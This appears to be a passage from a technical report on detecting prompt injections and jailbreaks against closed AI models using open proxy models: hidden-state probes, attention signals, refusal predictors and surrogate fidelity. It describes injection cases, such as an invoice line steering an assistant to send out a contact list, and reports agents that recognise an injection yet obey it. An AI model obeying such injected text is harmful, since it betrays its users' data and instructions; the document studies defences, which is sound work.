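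## Reading an open model's hidden states and attention

A defender can also read an open proxy's hidden states and attention. The proxy computes both in a single pass over the text, without writing a reply or running the backward pass that gradients require. Establishing what these signals measure is harder. Some detectors respond to any injected instruction, while others respond more strongly when the model is about to follow it.

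### From a hidden state to a probability

Let h be the hidden state of one token at one layer, a list of d numbers. A linear probe has a weight for each number and a constant b, and computes

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first line is a weighted sum, and the second converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had the weights (0.8, −0.5, 1.2) and the constant −1. The sum would be 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1 = 1.7, which gives a probability of 0.85. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the text.

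To train the probe, the defender runs labelled texts through the language model, saves the hidden states, and adjusts the weights so that p is high for attacks and low for clean texts. The usual method, logistic regression, minimises the average of

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a clean text. The language model itself doesn't change. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has only 4,097 adjustable numbers, so training it takes little computation.

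The defender has to choose a layer, a token and a set of labels. A token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. Many detectors therefore read the last token, the only one whose hidden state can reflect the whole text. Depending on the labels, the probe estimates either whether an injection is present or whether it succeeds.

### PIShield

PIShield, the detector in the invoice example, estimates whether an instruction is present. Zou and colleagues trained its probe on 20,000 texts, half of them clean. The clean half consisted of 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 100 to 10,000 words and 5,000 mostly short inputs from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and inputs. Each text in the other half contained an Alpaca instruction. The instruction appeared at a random point in a Wikipedia excerpt in 5,000 texts, followed a clean input in 2,500, and stood alone in 2,500. PIShield reads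 the untrusted text but not the user's request, so it detects instructions in general rather than a conflict with what the user wanted.

Zou and colleagues chose the layer by training a probe on each one and keeping the probe that was most accurate on a held-out fifth of the data. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this was layer 14 of 32. The last layer was not the best in any model they tested, perhaps because its hidden states mainly serve to predict the next token. A larger proxy did not help. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct were about as accurate overall as the probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the 70B probe missed 15% of the injections in long stories, compared with 2% for the 8B probe.

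Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with eight other detectors, three of which are in the table. The short texts come from four collections and the long documents from two.

| Detector | Injections missed, on average | Clean short texts flagged | Clean long documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 1.4% | 0–1% | 0–2% |
| Prompt Guard | 8.7% | 10–93% | 33–35% |
| DataSentinel | 10.4% | 0–1% | 100% |
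| Attention Tracker | 55.3% | 0% | 98–99% |

DataSentinel did far worse here than in its developers' tests, which used mostly short texts. It flagged every clean long document. The test procedure may have caused some of these false alarms, because Zou and colleagues split long documents for detectors that could not process them whole, and flagged a document if any piece looked suspicious. PIShield took 0.03 seconds per text, compared with 0.75 for DataSentinel.

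PIShield's error rates may be somewhat low for one of the two long collections because it consists of Wikipedia paragraphs like those in half of PIShield's clean training data. But PIShield flagged none of the clean stories in the other collection, and it missed only 6% of the injections in a large outside test set with unfamiliar kinds of task.

Zou and colleagues report no test of PIShield protecting a closed model. This is not a serious gap for detecting injections, since an injected instruction is present in the text whichever model reads it. It would matter to a defender who wanted to know whether the closed model would obey the instruction.

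### Attention moving away from the user's instruction

Attention shows more directly which text influences the reply. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the prompt's tokens. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) found that in certain heads, the last token normally puts much of its weight on the user's instruction but shifts it to the injected instruction during an attack. The paper calls this the distraction effect. In the invoice example, the weight would move from the request for a summary to the line about the contact list.

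Only a few heads show the effect clearly. To find them, Hung and colleagues gave the model 30 ordinary sentences, then the same sentences with a simple injection added. Let μ be the average weight on the instruction in one head and σ its standard deviation, with N for normal sentences and A for attacks. They kept a head if

(μ_N − 4σ_N) − (μ_A + 4σ_A) > 0

If a head has an average weight of 0.60 on normal sentences (standard deviation 0.03) and 0.20 on attacks (standard deviation 0.04), it scores 0.48 − 0.36 = 0.12 and passes. With the same averages but both standard deviations at 0.06, it would score −0.08 and fail.

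The focus score is the average weight on the instruction over the selected heads:

FS = (1/|H|) Σ A_h, summed over the heads h in H

H is the set of selected heads, and A_h is the total weight that the last token puts on the instruction in head h. Attention Tracker flags the text if the focus score falls below a threshold. In Llama-3-8B, the rule selected about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three. Those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on one dataset, and using every head lowered the AUROC to 0.821.

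Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open models with 1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 on 2,000 queries from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a second dataset. Known-answer detection scored 0.45 to 0.70 on the second dataset with the same models. The only attack data Attention Tracker needed was the 30 simple injections used to choose the attention heads.

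These results are hard to reconcile with the PIShield comparison, in which Attention Tracker missed 55.3% of injections. One difference is that the comparison used a fixed threshold, while AUROC doesn't depend on one. When Zou and colleagues varied the threshold, they found no single setting that kept both missed injections and false alarms low on all four short collections. Text length may matter too. Hung and colleagues found that the focus score falls only slightly as the untrusted text grows, but the documents in the later test had up to 10,000 words. A defender would therefore have to set the threshold using text from the actual application.

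A customer of a closed model can't compute this score on the protected model. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that developers could publish summary figures such as the focus score without revealing the attention weights. A score computed on a proxy shows whether the proxy is distracted, and is useful only if the protected model's attention shifts in a similar way.

### Hidden states in agents

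An agent may read a dozen emails, files and web pages during one task, only one of which contains an injection. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify when the agent has read the injection. They labelled a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. The probe reads the hidden state just before the agent starts its next response.

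The agents ran on eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. They did simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Dong and colleagues trained each probe on eight combinations of task, system prompt and attack wording, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic, because Dong and colleagues chose the reported layer by its score on the same test data. The best layer was the second of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B but the 38th of 78 in GLM-5.2, so a layer chosen for one proxy can't simply be used for another.

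One experiment came close to proxy monitoring. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B read records of agents running on the other models, then applied the probe trained on Qwen3-8B. The probe was about as accurate as probes that read each agent's own hidden states. They suggest that a small model could monitor a closed one in the same way. All the agents ran on open models, but the experiment still shows that a small proxy can recognise injections in a much larger model's work, though not that it can predict which injections the larger model will obey.

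The probes may not require a model that has been trained to follow instructions. Dong and colleagues trained probes on the base versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which lack this training, and got AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. But Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The two teams used different models, texts and measures, so it is unclear why their results differ. A defender can avoid the problem by using a proxy that has been trained to follow instructions.

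A model can also recognise an injection and follow it anyway. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which the probe on Qwen3-8B had correctly detected an injection, using GPT-5.4 to classify the agent's written reasoning and the action that followed. In 47.0% of the turns, the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but didn't act accordingly. In 30.9%, it didn't mention the risk in its reasoning. It recognised the risk and acted safely in only 22.1%. These turns came from especially difficult settings, so the proportions don't describe ordinary use.

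### When an attack is present but fails

The value of an alarm depends on how often the protected model obeys injections. In the AgentDojo experiments, Qwen3-8B carried out the attacker's goal in 24.1% of the runs where it encountered an injection, and GLM-5.2 did so in 0.4%. A perfect injection detector would raise an alarm in every run with an injection, so about 249 of every 250 alarms on GLM-5.2 would be for attacks that fail.

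Blocking such an attack also blocks the user's task. If the assistant would have ignored the line about the contact list, withholding the invoice only deprives the user of a summary. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, count this as over-refusal and measure it separately from false alarms on clean text. Their two main measures are

over-refusal = failed attacks blocked / all failed attacks

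remaining attack success = successful attacks let through / all attacks

Suppose 100 emails contain injections, and the protected model would obey 20 of them. Blocking all 100 leaves no successful attacks but gives an over-refusal rate of 100%. A monitor that blocks 18 of the 20 successful attacks and 8 of the 80 failed ones has an over-refusal rate of 10% and a remaining success rate of 2%. Some defenders may still prefer to block every injection. A bank, for example, might not want a summary of any document that an attacker has altered, and a failed attempt can be a sign that a more effective one is coming.

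Qin and colleagues use two probes on attention. For each head, they divide the last token's attention weight on the instruction by its combined weight on the instruction and the untrusted text. If a head puts 0.3 on the instruction, 0.1 on the untrusted text and 0.6 on formatting tokens, the ratio is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. One probe uses the ratios for all heads to estimate whether an injection is present, and the other uses them to estimate whether the model will obey it. The system blocks the text only if both scores are high.

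Detecting an injection and predicting whether it will succeed require separately trained probes. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite results from BASIS on six open models. A probe that detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000 separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of only 0.707, while a probe trained on success reached 0.953. Success was harder to predict from an agent's hidden states. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976 with labels for exposure, but only 0.825 to 0.891 with labels for the attack's final success.

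Gupta and Tembey of Operant AI compared five signals on the same kinds of prompt. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Every prompt contained a trusted task and a piece of outside content. GPT-5.6-luna judged each reply twice, and a further check settled disagreements and doubtful cases. An attack counted as successful only if the reply carried out the injected instructions. On Qwen, 800 attacks succeeded, and on Gemma, 569. Gupta and Tembey then measured how well each signal separated successful and unsuccessful attacks from the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

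The role probe estimates how closely a model's hidden states for the outside content resemble those for a system prompt. J-Lens, a method from Anthropic, translates hidden states into words that the model might be about to use, and the detector built on it looks for words such as "injection" and "fraud". The table gives the AUROC for each group, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.03 or less.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
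|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe of Dong and colleagues | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

A single score for all attacks would hide how the detectors differ on failed and successful ones. PIShield and Attention Tracker scored almost the same over all 2,000 attacks on Qwen (0.793 and 0.794), but PIShield was much better at detecting the attacks that failed and Attention Tracker the ones that succeeded. On Gemma, J-Lens was barely better than guessing at detecting successful attacks.

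Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection produces a strong sign of an attack and is easy for the model to reject. A subtler one may be harder to recognise but influence the reply more. Attention Tracker measures something closer to that influence, because a model has to draw on the injected text to obey it. Hung and colleagues had already found that the most successful kinds of attack also drew the most attention away from the instruction.

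This explanation doesn't account for the exposure probe. Like PIShield, it reads the hidden state of the final token and learns from labels that record only whether an injection is present, yet it detected successful attacks better than PIShield did. The training data may explain the difference, since the exposure probe was trained on agent records and PIShield on single prompts. PIShield was also at a disadvantage because it had to read the whole prompt, including the legitimate task, instead of the outside content alone, so its results here don't show how well the original design would separate successful attacks from harmless ones.

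The choice of attacks may also have affected the results. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with successful versions strengthened with extra wording. These make up 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen (7%) and 234 of the 569 on Gemma (41%), so the detectors on Gemma may have responded partly to the extra wording. The wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same split between signals appears on Qwen, where few of the successful attacks had been strengthened.

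A proxy can detect an injected instruction without closely resembling the protected model. But to predict whether the injection will succeed, the proxy needs internal signals that track what the protected model will do. Qin and colleagues, like Gupta and Tembey, avoid this problem by reading the internal signals of the attacked model itself. A customer of a closed model could use the model's replies to label past injections by whether it obeyed them, then train a probe on the proxy with those labels.

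### Attacks unlike the training examples

A probe may also fail on attacks that differ from its training data. Kirch, Field and Casper (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained probes on open models' hidden states to predict which of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made using 35 attack methods, would succeed. The probes did well on new prompts from methods in their training data but much less well on prompts from other methods. This suggests that different jailbreaks work through different internal mechanisms.

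The source of the data can also mislead a probe. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Max Fomin of Zenity, a vendor of security products for AI agents, trained probes on 105,000 texts from 18 public datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.996 on held-out texts from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when he removed one dataset at a time from training and tested the probe on it. In six datasets with official test sets, holding out the whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points. Across four models from three families, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165.

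The usual test is too easy because many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts. If every company email in the training data is harmless, a probe can score well by recognising company emails. Fomin found that a classifier could identify a text's dataset from its hidden states about 89% of the time, so a probe can readily use this information. Accuracy also fell on datasets that mixed attacks and harmless texts, so the problem was not limited to datasets of only one kind. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't remove the gap.

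The best token to read also varied. On the LLMail dataset, reading the last token of the user's message gave 71% accuracy, compared with 29% for the last token of the full prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the last token of the full prompt was better, with 65% accuracy compared with 43%. A token chosen using one kind of attack may therefore work poorly for another.

Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post about the same work, describes a system that is already structured as a proxy monitor. It runs each prompt or conversation through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, separately from the agent it protects. The table compares the system's probe, at the higher of its two thresholds, with two guard models and with the same Llama model acting as a judge. The first five rows give detection rates, and the last gives the false-positive rate.

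| Kind of text | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 | Llama as judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% | 85.2% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Indirect injections | 37.3% | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Injections in tool results | not tested | not tested | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Attempts to extract secrets | 100.0% | 15.2% | 31.8% | 68.7% |
| Harmless business requests | 0.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

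The probe's main advantage is in detecting injections. The judge uses the same model but caught only 7.1% of indirect injections, which suggests that the model's hidden states hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. The judge caught far more of the plainly harmful requests, of which the probe detected only 69.7% even at its lower threshold. This contradicts Zenity Labs' claim that the probe does better than the judge in every category. Zenity Labs considers the false-positive rate too high for the probe to work alone and recommends it as one stage in a larger system. As a vendor, Zenity has an interest in the result, but it has released the data and code so that others can check it.

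The probes of Dong and colleagues generalised better to new data. After training on AgentDojo, the Qwen3-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks. One likely reason is that the clean and exposed turns came from the same simulated environments, so the probe couldn't infer the label from the environment. The task was also narrower, because the probe had to find injections in tool results rather than every kind of malicious prompt. With few training examples, the probe fitted its training data well but did worse on new settings, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. A defender can do the same by collecting clean and attacked examples from each source the application uses and holding out whole sources for testing.

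### What direct access adds

A developer who reads the protected model's own hidden states and attention doesn't have to assume that another model reacts the same way. This also takes very little extra computation, because the model already produces both when it answers the user. Anthropic's *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) found that probes on a model's own hidden states could match a small separate classifier with almost no additional computation. A proxy requires another model and another pass over the text, but at 0.03 seconds for PIShield, this is a minor disadvantage. The greater disadvantage is losing information about how the protected model itself reacts.

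Direct access also lets the developer intervene without blocking the task. Dong and colleagues used their probe to decide when to add a short warning about injected instructions at the start of an agent's reasoning. In difficult settings, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B, and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. Adding the warning at every turn was about as effective against attacks but made the agents worse at ordinary work. Qwen3-8B completed 54.3% of clean tasks with the constant warning and 69.1% when the warning appeared only when the probe triggered it.

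Customers of a closed model usually can't write into its reasoning, but they can add a reminder to a tool result before the model reads it. When Dong and colleagues added one to every tool result, the success rate of attacks fell from 47.2% to 18.2% on Qwen3-8B but rose slightly, from 7.7% to 8.5%, on Qwen3.5-2B. A customer could use a proxy's alarm to decide when to add the reminder, which would let the user's task continue after a false alarm or a failed attack.

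## Training a proxy to predict the closed model's answers

With the proxies described so far, the defender sees only how the proxy reacts and has to assume that the closed model reacts similarly. Training the proxy on the closed model's past answers lets the defender rely less on that assumption. This approach doesn't need log-probabilities or hidden states, because the text of an answer is enough to tell whether the model refused.

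The defender collects prompts on many topics, including harmless requests, plainly harmful ones and known attacks. The application sends each prompt to the closed model several times with its usual system prompt, and a person or a classifier records whether the model refuses each time. For the invoice with the hidden instruction, the defender would record whether the assistant tried to send the contact list, and would use simulated tools so that no real data leaves the mailbox. The defender then trains a small model to predict from the prompt alone how often the closed model complies, and tests it on topics that are not in the training data.

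The closed model also answers most harmless requests, so a high predicted compliance rate isn't enough to flag a prompt as an attack. The monitor needs further evidence, such as a guard model's classification. Alternatively, the defender can record whether each reply was harmful, rather than whether the model complied, and train the proxy to predict that. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates predicting whether a model should refuse a request, which takes ethical judgement, from predicting whether a particular model will refuse it. A guard model makes the first kind of prediction, and a proxy trained on compliance makes the second.

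### Why one answer per prompt is not enough

Suppose the closed model answers a prompt in 5 of 20 trials, an estimated compliance rate of 25%. A defender who tried the prompt once would have a 75% chance of recording a refusal, and the prompt would then look like one the model always refuses. But an attacker who sent it ten times would have a 94% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94).

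To train the proxy on rates, the defender can minimise the loss

L = −Σᵢ [kᵢ ln pᵢ + (nᵢ − kᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

where nᵢ is the number of trials for prompt i, kᵢ is the number of times the closed model answered, and pᵢ is the proxy's prediction. With 5 answers in 20 trials, the prompt's loss is lowest at p = 0.25. With a single refusal, it is lowest at p = 0. Such errors partly average out in training if the data contains many similar prompts, but they also distort the test. A proxy that correctly expects a refusal would be wrong about one answer in four. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) makes the general point that even a perfect predictor is limited by the randomness of the model it predicts.

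After twenty trials, the true rate could still plausibly lie anywhere between 11% and 47%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that relying on a single reply misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three replies per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Three replies are too few for the prompt in the example, since all three would be refusals 42% of the time.

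### Predicting refusals from the prompt

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, trained three models to predict from a prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse it. They first labelled ChatGPT's replies to 1,706 prompts by hand and used the labels to train a classifier that recognised refusals with 96.5% accuracy. This classifier then labelled ChatGPT's replies to 10,000 Quora questions. Reuter and Schulze trained the three prediction models on those labels and tested them on 985 Quora questions that they had labelled by hand.

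The best of the three, based on Google's small language model BERT, was right 75.9% of the time. Logistic regression on words and short phrases reached 73.9%. Reuter and Schulze give no baseline, but one can be calculated from their figures. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the 400 sincere questions they sampled and 53% of the 600 "insincere" ones, which were meant to shock or state an opinion. A predictor that always guessed "complies" would therefore be right about 69% of the time, so BERT improved on it by only about seven points.

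The labels may explain part of the weak result. Of the 646 hand-labelled replies that Reuter and Schulze counted as refusals, 300 were not outright rejections. Most of those answered a more acceptable question or contradicted the user's premise. Reuter and Schulze also asked ChatGPT each question only once, and they suggest repeating the questions to predict how often it refuses. The word-based model relied on cues such as controversial names, demographic groups and insults, which a jailbreak that disguises its subject might not contain.

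The defender could instead ask the closed model whether it would refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested this with 300 requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The model predicted its response and then received the same request in a new conversation. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

| Model | All requests | Refused about one time in three | Refused about two times in three |
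|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

The overall accuracy is much higher than that of Reuter and Schulze's predictor, but most of the requests were easy to predict. For requests that the model refused only sometimes, always guessing the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did no better than that, and the Claude models did about ten percentage points better.

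Gondil's test used three answers per request, so a request's refusal rate could normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. This made a rate between 40% and 60% nearly impossible, so the fact that almost no request had one is little evidence for Gondil's conclusion that models are rarely undecided. The test also used plain requests, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict its response to a jailbreak. An attack that takes over the closed model might also take over its prediction.

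Accuracy also depends on what the defender chooses to predict. Gondil counted partial refusals as refusals. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model correctly predicted 91% of the time which of two prompts GPT-4o mini was more likely to answer substantively, and 69% of the time which it was more likely to answer harmfully.

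### Predicting a larger model's mistakes

There is more evidence on predicting whether a model will answer correctly, using a predictor called an assessor. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2022) built an assessor from 100 decision trees to predict when GPT-3 would fail at reformatting data such as dates and email addresses. It used the model's size and type, along with simple features of the prompt, such as whether it contained digits. For the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, the assessor's AUROC was 0.917. The probability GPT-3 assigned to its own answer was a slightly better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.944, but it is available only after GPT-3 has answered.

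Zhou and colleagues then rejected every input to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 21.7% of inputs across the four GPT-3 models and avoided 46% of the failures, but also lost 226 correct answers. The task was narrow, and part of the high AUROC probably comes from an easy cue, the number of worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3 did much better when there were more of them.

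Assessors can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested this more broadly by comparing three assessors that predicted the success of 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The first was Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the questions and results. The second used a language model's ratings of what each question demands, such as logical reasoning or scientific knowledge. The third averaged standard numerical representations of the question's words. The table gives each assessor's AUROC for two closed OpenAI models on familiar tasks, on tasks left out of training, and on whole benchmarks left out of training.

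| Assessor | Model predicted | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o | 0.879 | 0.831 | 0.740 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | o1 | 0.848 | 0.761 | 0.704 |
| Ratings of demands | GPT-4o | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.826 |
| Ratings of demands | o1 | 0.853 | 0.811 | 0.710 |
| Averaged words | GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.789 | 0.398 |
| Averaged words | o1 | 0.810 | 0.730 | 0.404 |

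The three assessors performed almost equally well on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the word-based one did worse than guessing, which testing only on familiar questions would not have revealed. The one based on demand ratings did better, particularly for GPT-4o. A defender might similarly rate prompts for the harm requested, the authority claimed and the way the request is disguised, then use those ratings to predict whether the model will comply. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding safety scales, but their results concern whether answers are correct, so it is unknown whether demand ratings would also be better for predicting refusals.

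### Estimating a closed model's confidence

An open model can sometimes provide a signal that isn't available from a closed model, even without being trained on the closed model's answers. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried to identify which of a closed model's answers were likely to be wrong. They could ask the model to state its confidence, but they couldn't see its token probabilities. They therefore gave the same multiple-choice question to Llama 2 70B, an open model, and used the probability it assigned to its own answer as the confidence score for the closed model's answer, even when the two answers differed.

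The table gives the average AUROC for separating correct answers from wrong ones over 12 sets of questions.

| Closed model | Its stated confidence | Llama 2 70B's probability | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |

Llama 2's probabilities were much more informative than GPT-3.5's stated confidence, but only slightly more informative than GPT-4's. The same probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.738 for Llama 2's own answers and a lower AUROC for every closed model's answers, with the lowest for GPT-4's. All these models date from 2023, and the gap between an open surrogate and a current closed model may be larger or smaller.

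The method works because the models get many of the same questions wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.39 between which questions GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answered correctly. The correlation was only 0.19 for the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also a less useful surrogate. The surrogate can mislead when the two models get different questions wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 2 70B's AUROC for GPT-4 was only about 0.54, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

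The combined score is

C = (1 − α) C_closed + α C_open

where C_closed is the closed model's stated confidence, C_open is the open model's probability, and α sets the weight of the open model. A very small α is enough. GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, which makes it impossible to rank them. If Llama 2's probabilities for two such answers are 0.95 and 0.40, an α of 0.001 turns the scores into 0.90005 and 0.89950. The order now comes from Llama 2, while answers with clearly different stated confidence keep their places. This alone raised the AUROC for GPT-4 from 0.646 to 0.692.

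For attack detection, the result supports combining a proxy's score with whatever the closed model still reveals. It doesn't establish that an open model's probability of refusing would track a closed model's, because each developer decides separately what its models should refuse, while a question's difficulty depends largely on the question itself.

### Topics, rare successes and cost

Because refusal rates vary by topic, a proxy can score well just by recognising the topic. Suppose a closed model refuses 90% of prompts about weapons and 10% of prompts about fraud, and the test contains equal numbers of each. A proxy that only distinguished the two topics would have an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting refusals, but would do no better than chance within either topic. The defender should therefore measure the AUROC within each topic as well as on new topics. The topics on which refusals are hard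 to predict also differ between models. In Gondil's test, the Claude models predicted their own responses to hate-speech requests almost perfectly, while GPT-5.2 predicted its own with only 82.2% accuracy.

Successful attacks may be scarce in the training data. At the 0.4% success rate that Dong and colleagues measured on GLM-5.2, 10,000 attacked runs would yield about 40 successes, and a proxy that always predicted failure would be right 99.6% of the time but detect none of them. The defender can add more successful attacks to the training data, but must then correct the proxy's predicted probabilities. If half the training examples are successes and the real success rate is 1%, an uncorrected prediction of 90% means a real chance of about 8%.

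Repeated trials also require many calls to the closed model. Testing 5,000 prompts 20 times each takes 100,000 calls, and the defender has to repeat at least some of them when the provider changes the model. Sending each prompt three times and continuing only if the replies differ would save calls, but for a prompt with a 25% compliance rate, the three replies would agree 44% of the time, so the defender would often stop too early. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) proposes describing each new model by its results on a small set of reference questions, so that an assessor trained on earlier models can predict its performance on other questions.

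The provider's terms may restrict using its model's replies to train another model. Before collecting data, a defender should check the current terms, including whether any restriction covers a classifier that only predicts refusals and whether the provider allows large numbers of test attacks.

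## Whether models that agree do so for the same reasons

A proxy may predict a closed model's answers well but react to different parts of the text. Attackers work by changing the text, so if a planted sentence sways the protected model but not the proxy, a monitor that waits for the proxy to misbehave will miss the attack. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested whether models that give the same answers rely on the same parts of the input. It used ordinary classification tasks, not attacks, so applying its results to attack detection is an inference.

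### Measuring answers and reasons

In the main test, each model read a short passage and answered a question about it with "true" or "false". The log-odds show how strongly the model favours one answer over the other:

ℓ(x) = ln P(true | x) − ln P(false | x)

If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and "false" a probability of 0.05, the log-odds are ln 18, or about 2.9. A negative value means the model favours "false". A customer can compute the log-odds for any closed model that returns log-probabilities.

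Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over all the prompts. It is 1 if one model's log-odds are an exact linear function of the other's, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

To find out which parts of a prompt a model relied on, Chlenski and colleagues removed one part at a time and asked again. The resulting change in log-odds is the leave-one-out attribution of part i:

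aᵢ(x) = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without part i)

Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' attributions, taken over all the parts of all the prompts.

Suppose a passage reads, "The museum is open every day. On Mondays, admission is half price." Models A and B both answer "true" with log-odds of 4 when asked whether the museum opens on Mondays. Removing the first sentence lowers A's log-odds to 1 but leaves B's at 4, and removing only the second lowers B's to 1 but leaves A's at 4. The table shows the attributions for this question and three others like it.

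| Question | Log-odds of both models | A, sentence 1 | A, sentence 2 | B, sentence 1 | B, sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fourth | −4 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

The prediction fidelity is 1, because the two models always have the same log-odds. The attribution fidelity is 0, because A relies only on the first sentence and B only on the second. Rewriting the first sentence could change A's answer without affecting B's.

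### Results for eleven models

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families. They ran five open models themselves (Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters) and used six through an API (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and three larger Llama models). The Llama weights are public, so only three of the six hosted models were closed in the usual sense. The test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. The table gives the median over pairs of models.

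| Measure | All 55 pairs | 30 pairs of an open and a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | 0.718 | 0.669 |
| Attribution fidelity, removing one sentence | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| Attribution fidelity, removing one word | 0.168 | 0.130 |

An attribution fidelity of 0.404 means that an open model's attributions account for about 40% of the variation in a hosted model's. Random variation explains little of the shortfall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave slightly different results when Chlenski and colleagues repeated the test, but the pair could still have reached an attribution fidelity of up to 0.913.

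Some of the agreement does not depend on the passage's content. For instance, removing the question pushes almost any model away from its answer. To estimate this effect, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among parts with the same role and position, across prompts with the same correct answer and the same pair of model answers. This still gave a fidelity of 0.175. When they counted only sentences from the passage, shuffling gave 0.017, while the real attributions gave 0.404 over all pairs and 0.365 for pairs of an open and a hosted model, so the models did partly agree on which sentences mattered.

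The results leave out many cases in which a hosted model was nearly certain. The interface returned only the 19 most likely first tokens, so when GPT-4.1 strongly favoured "true", for example, the value for "false" was often missing. In pairs that included GPT-4.1, both models had usable values for only about three-quarters of the parts.

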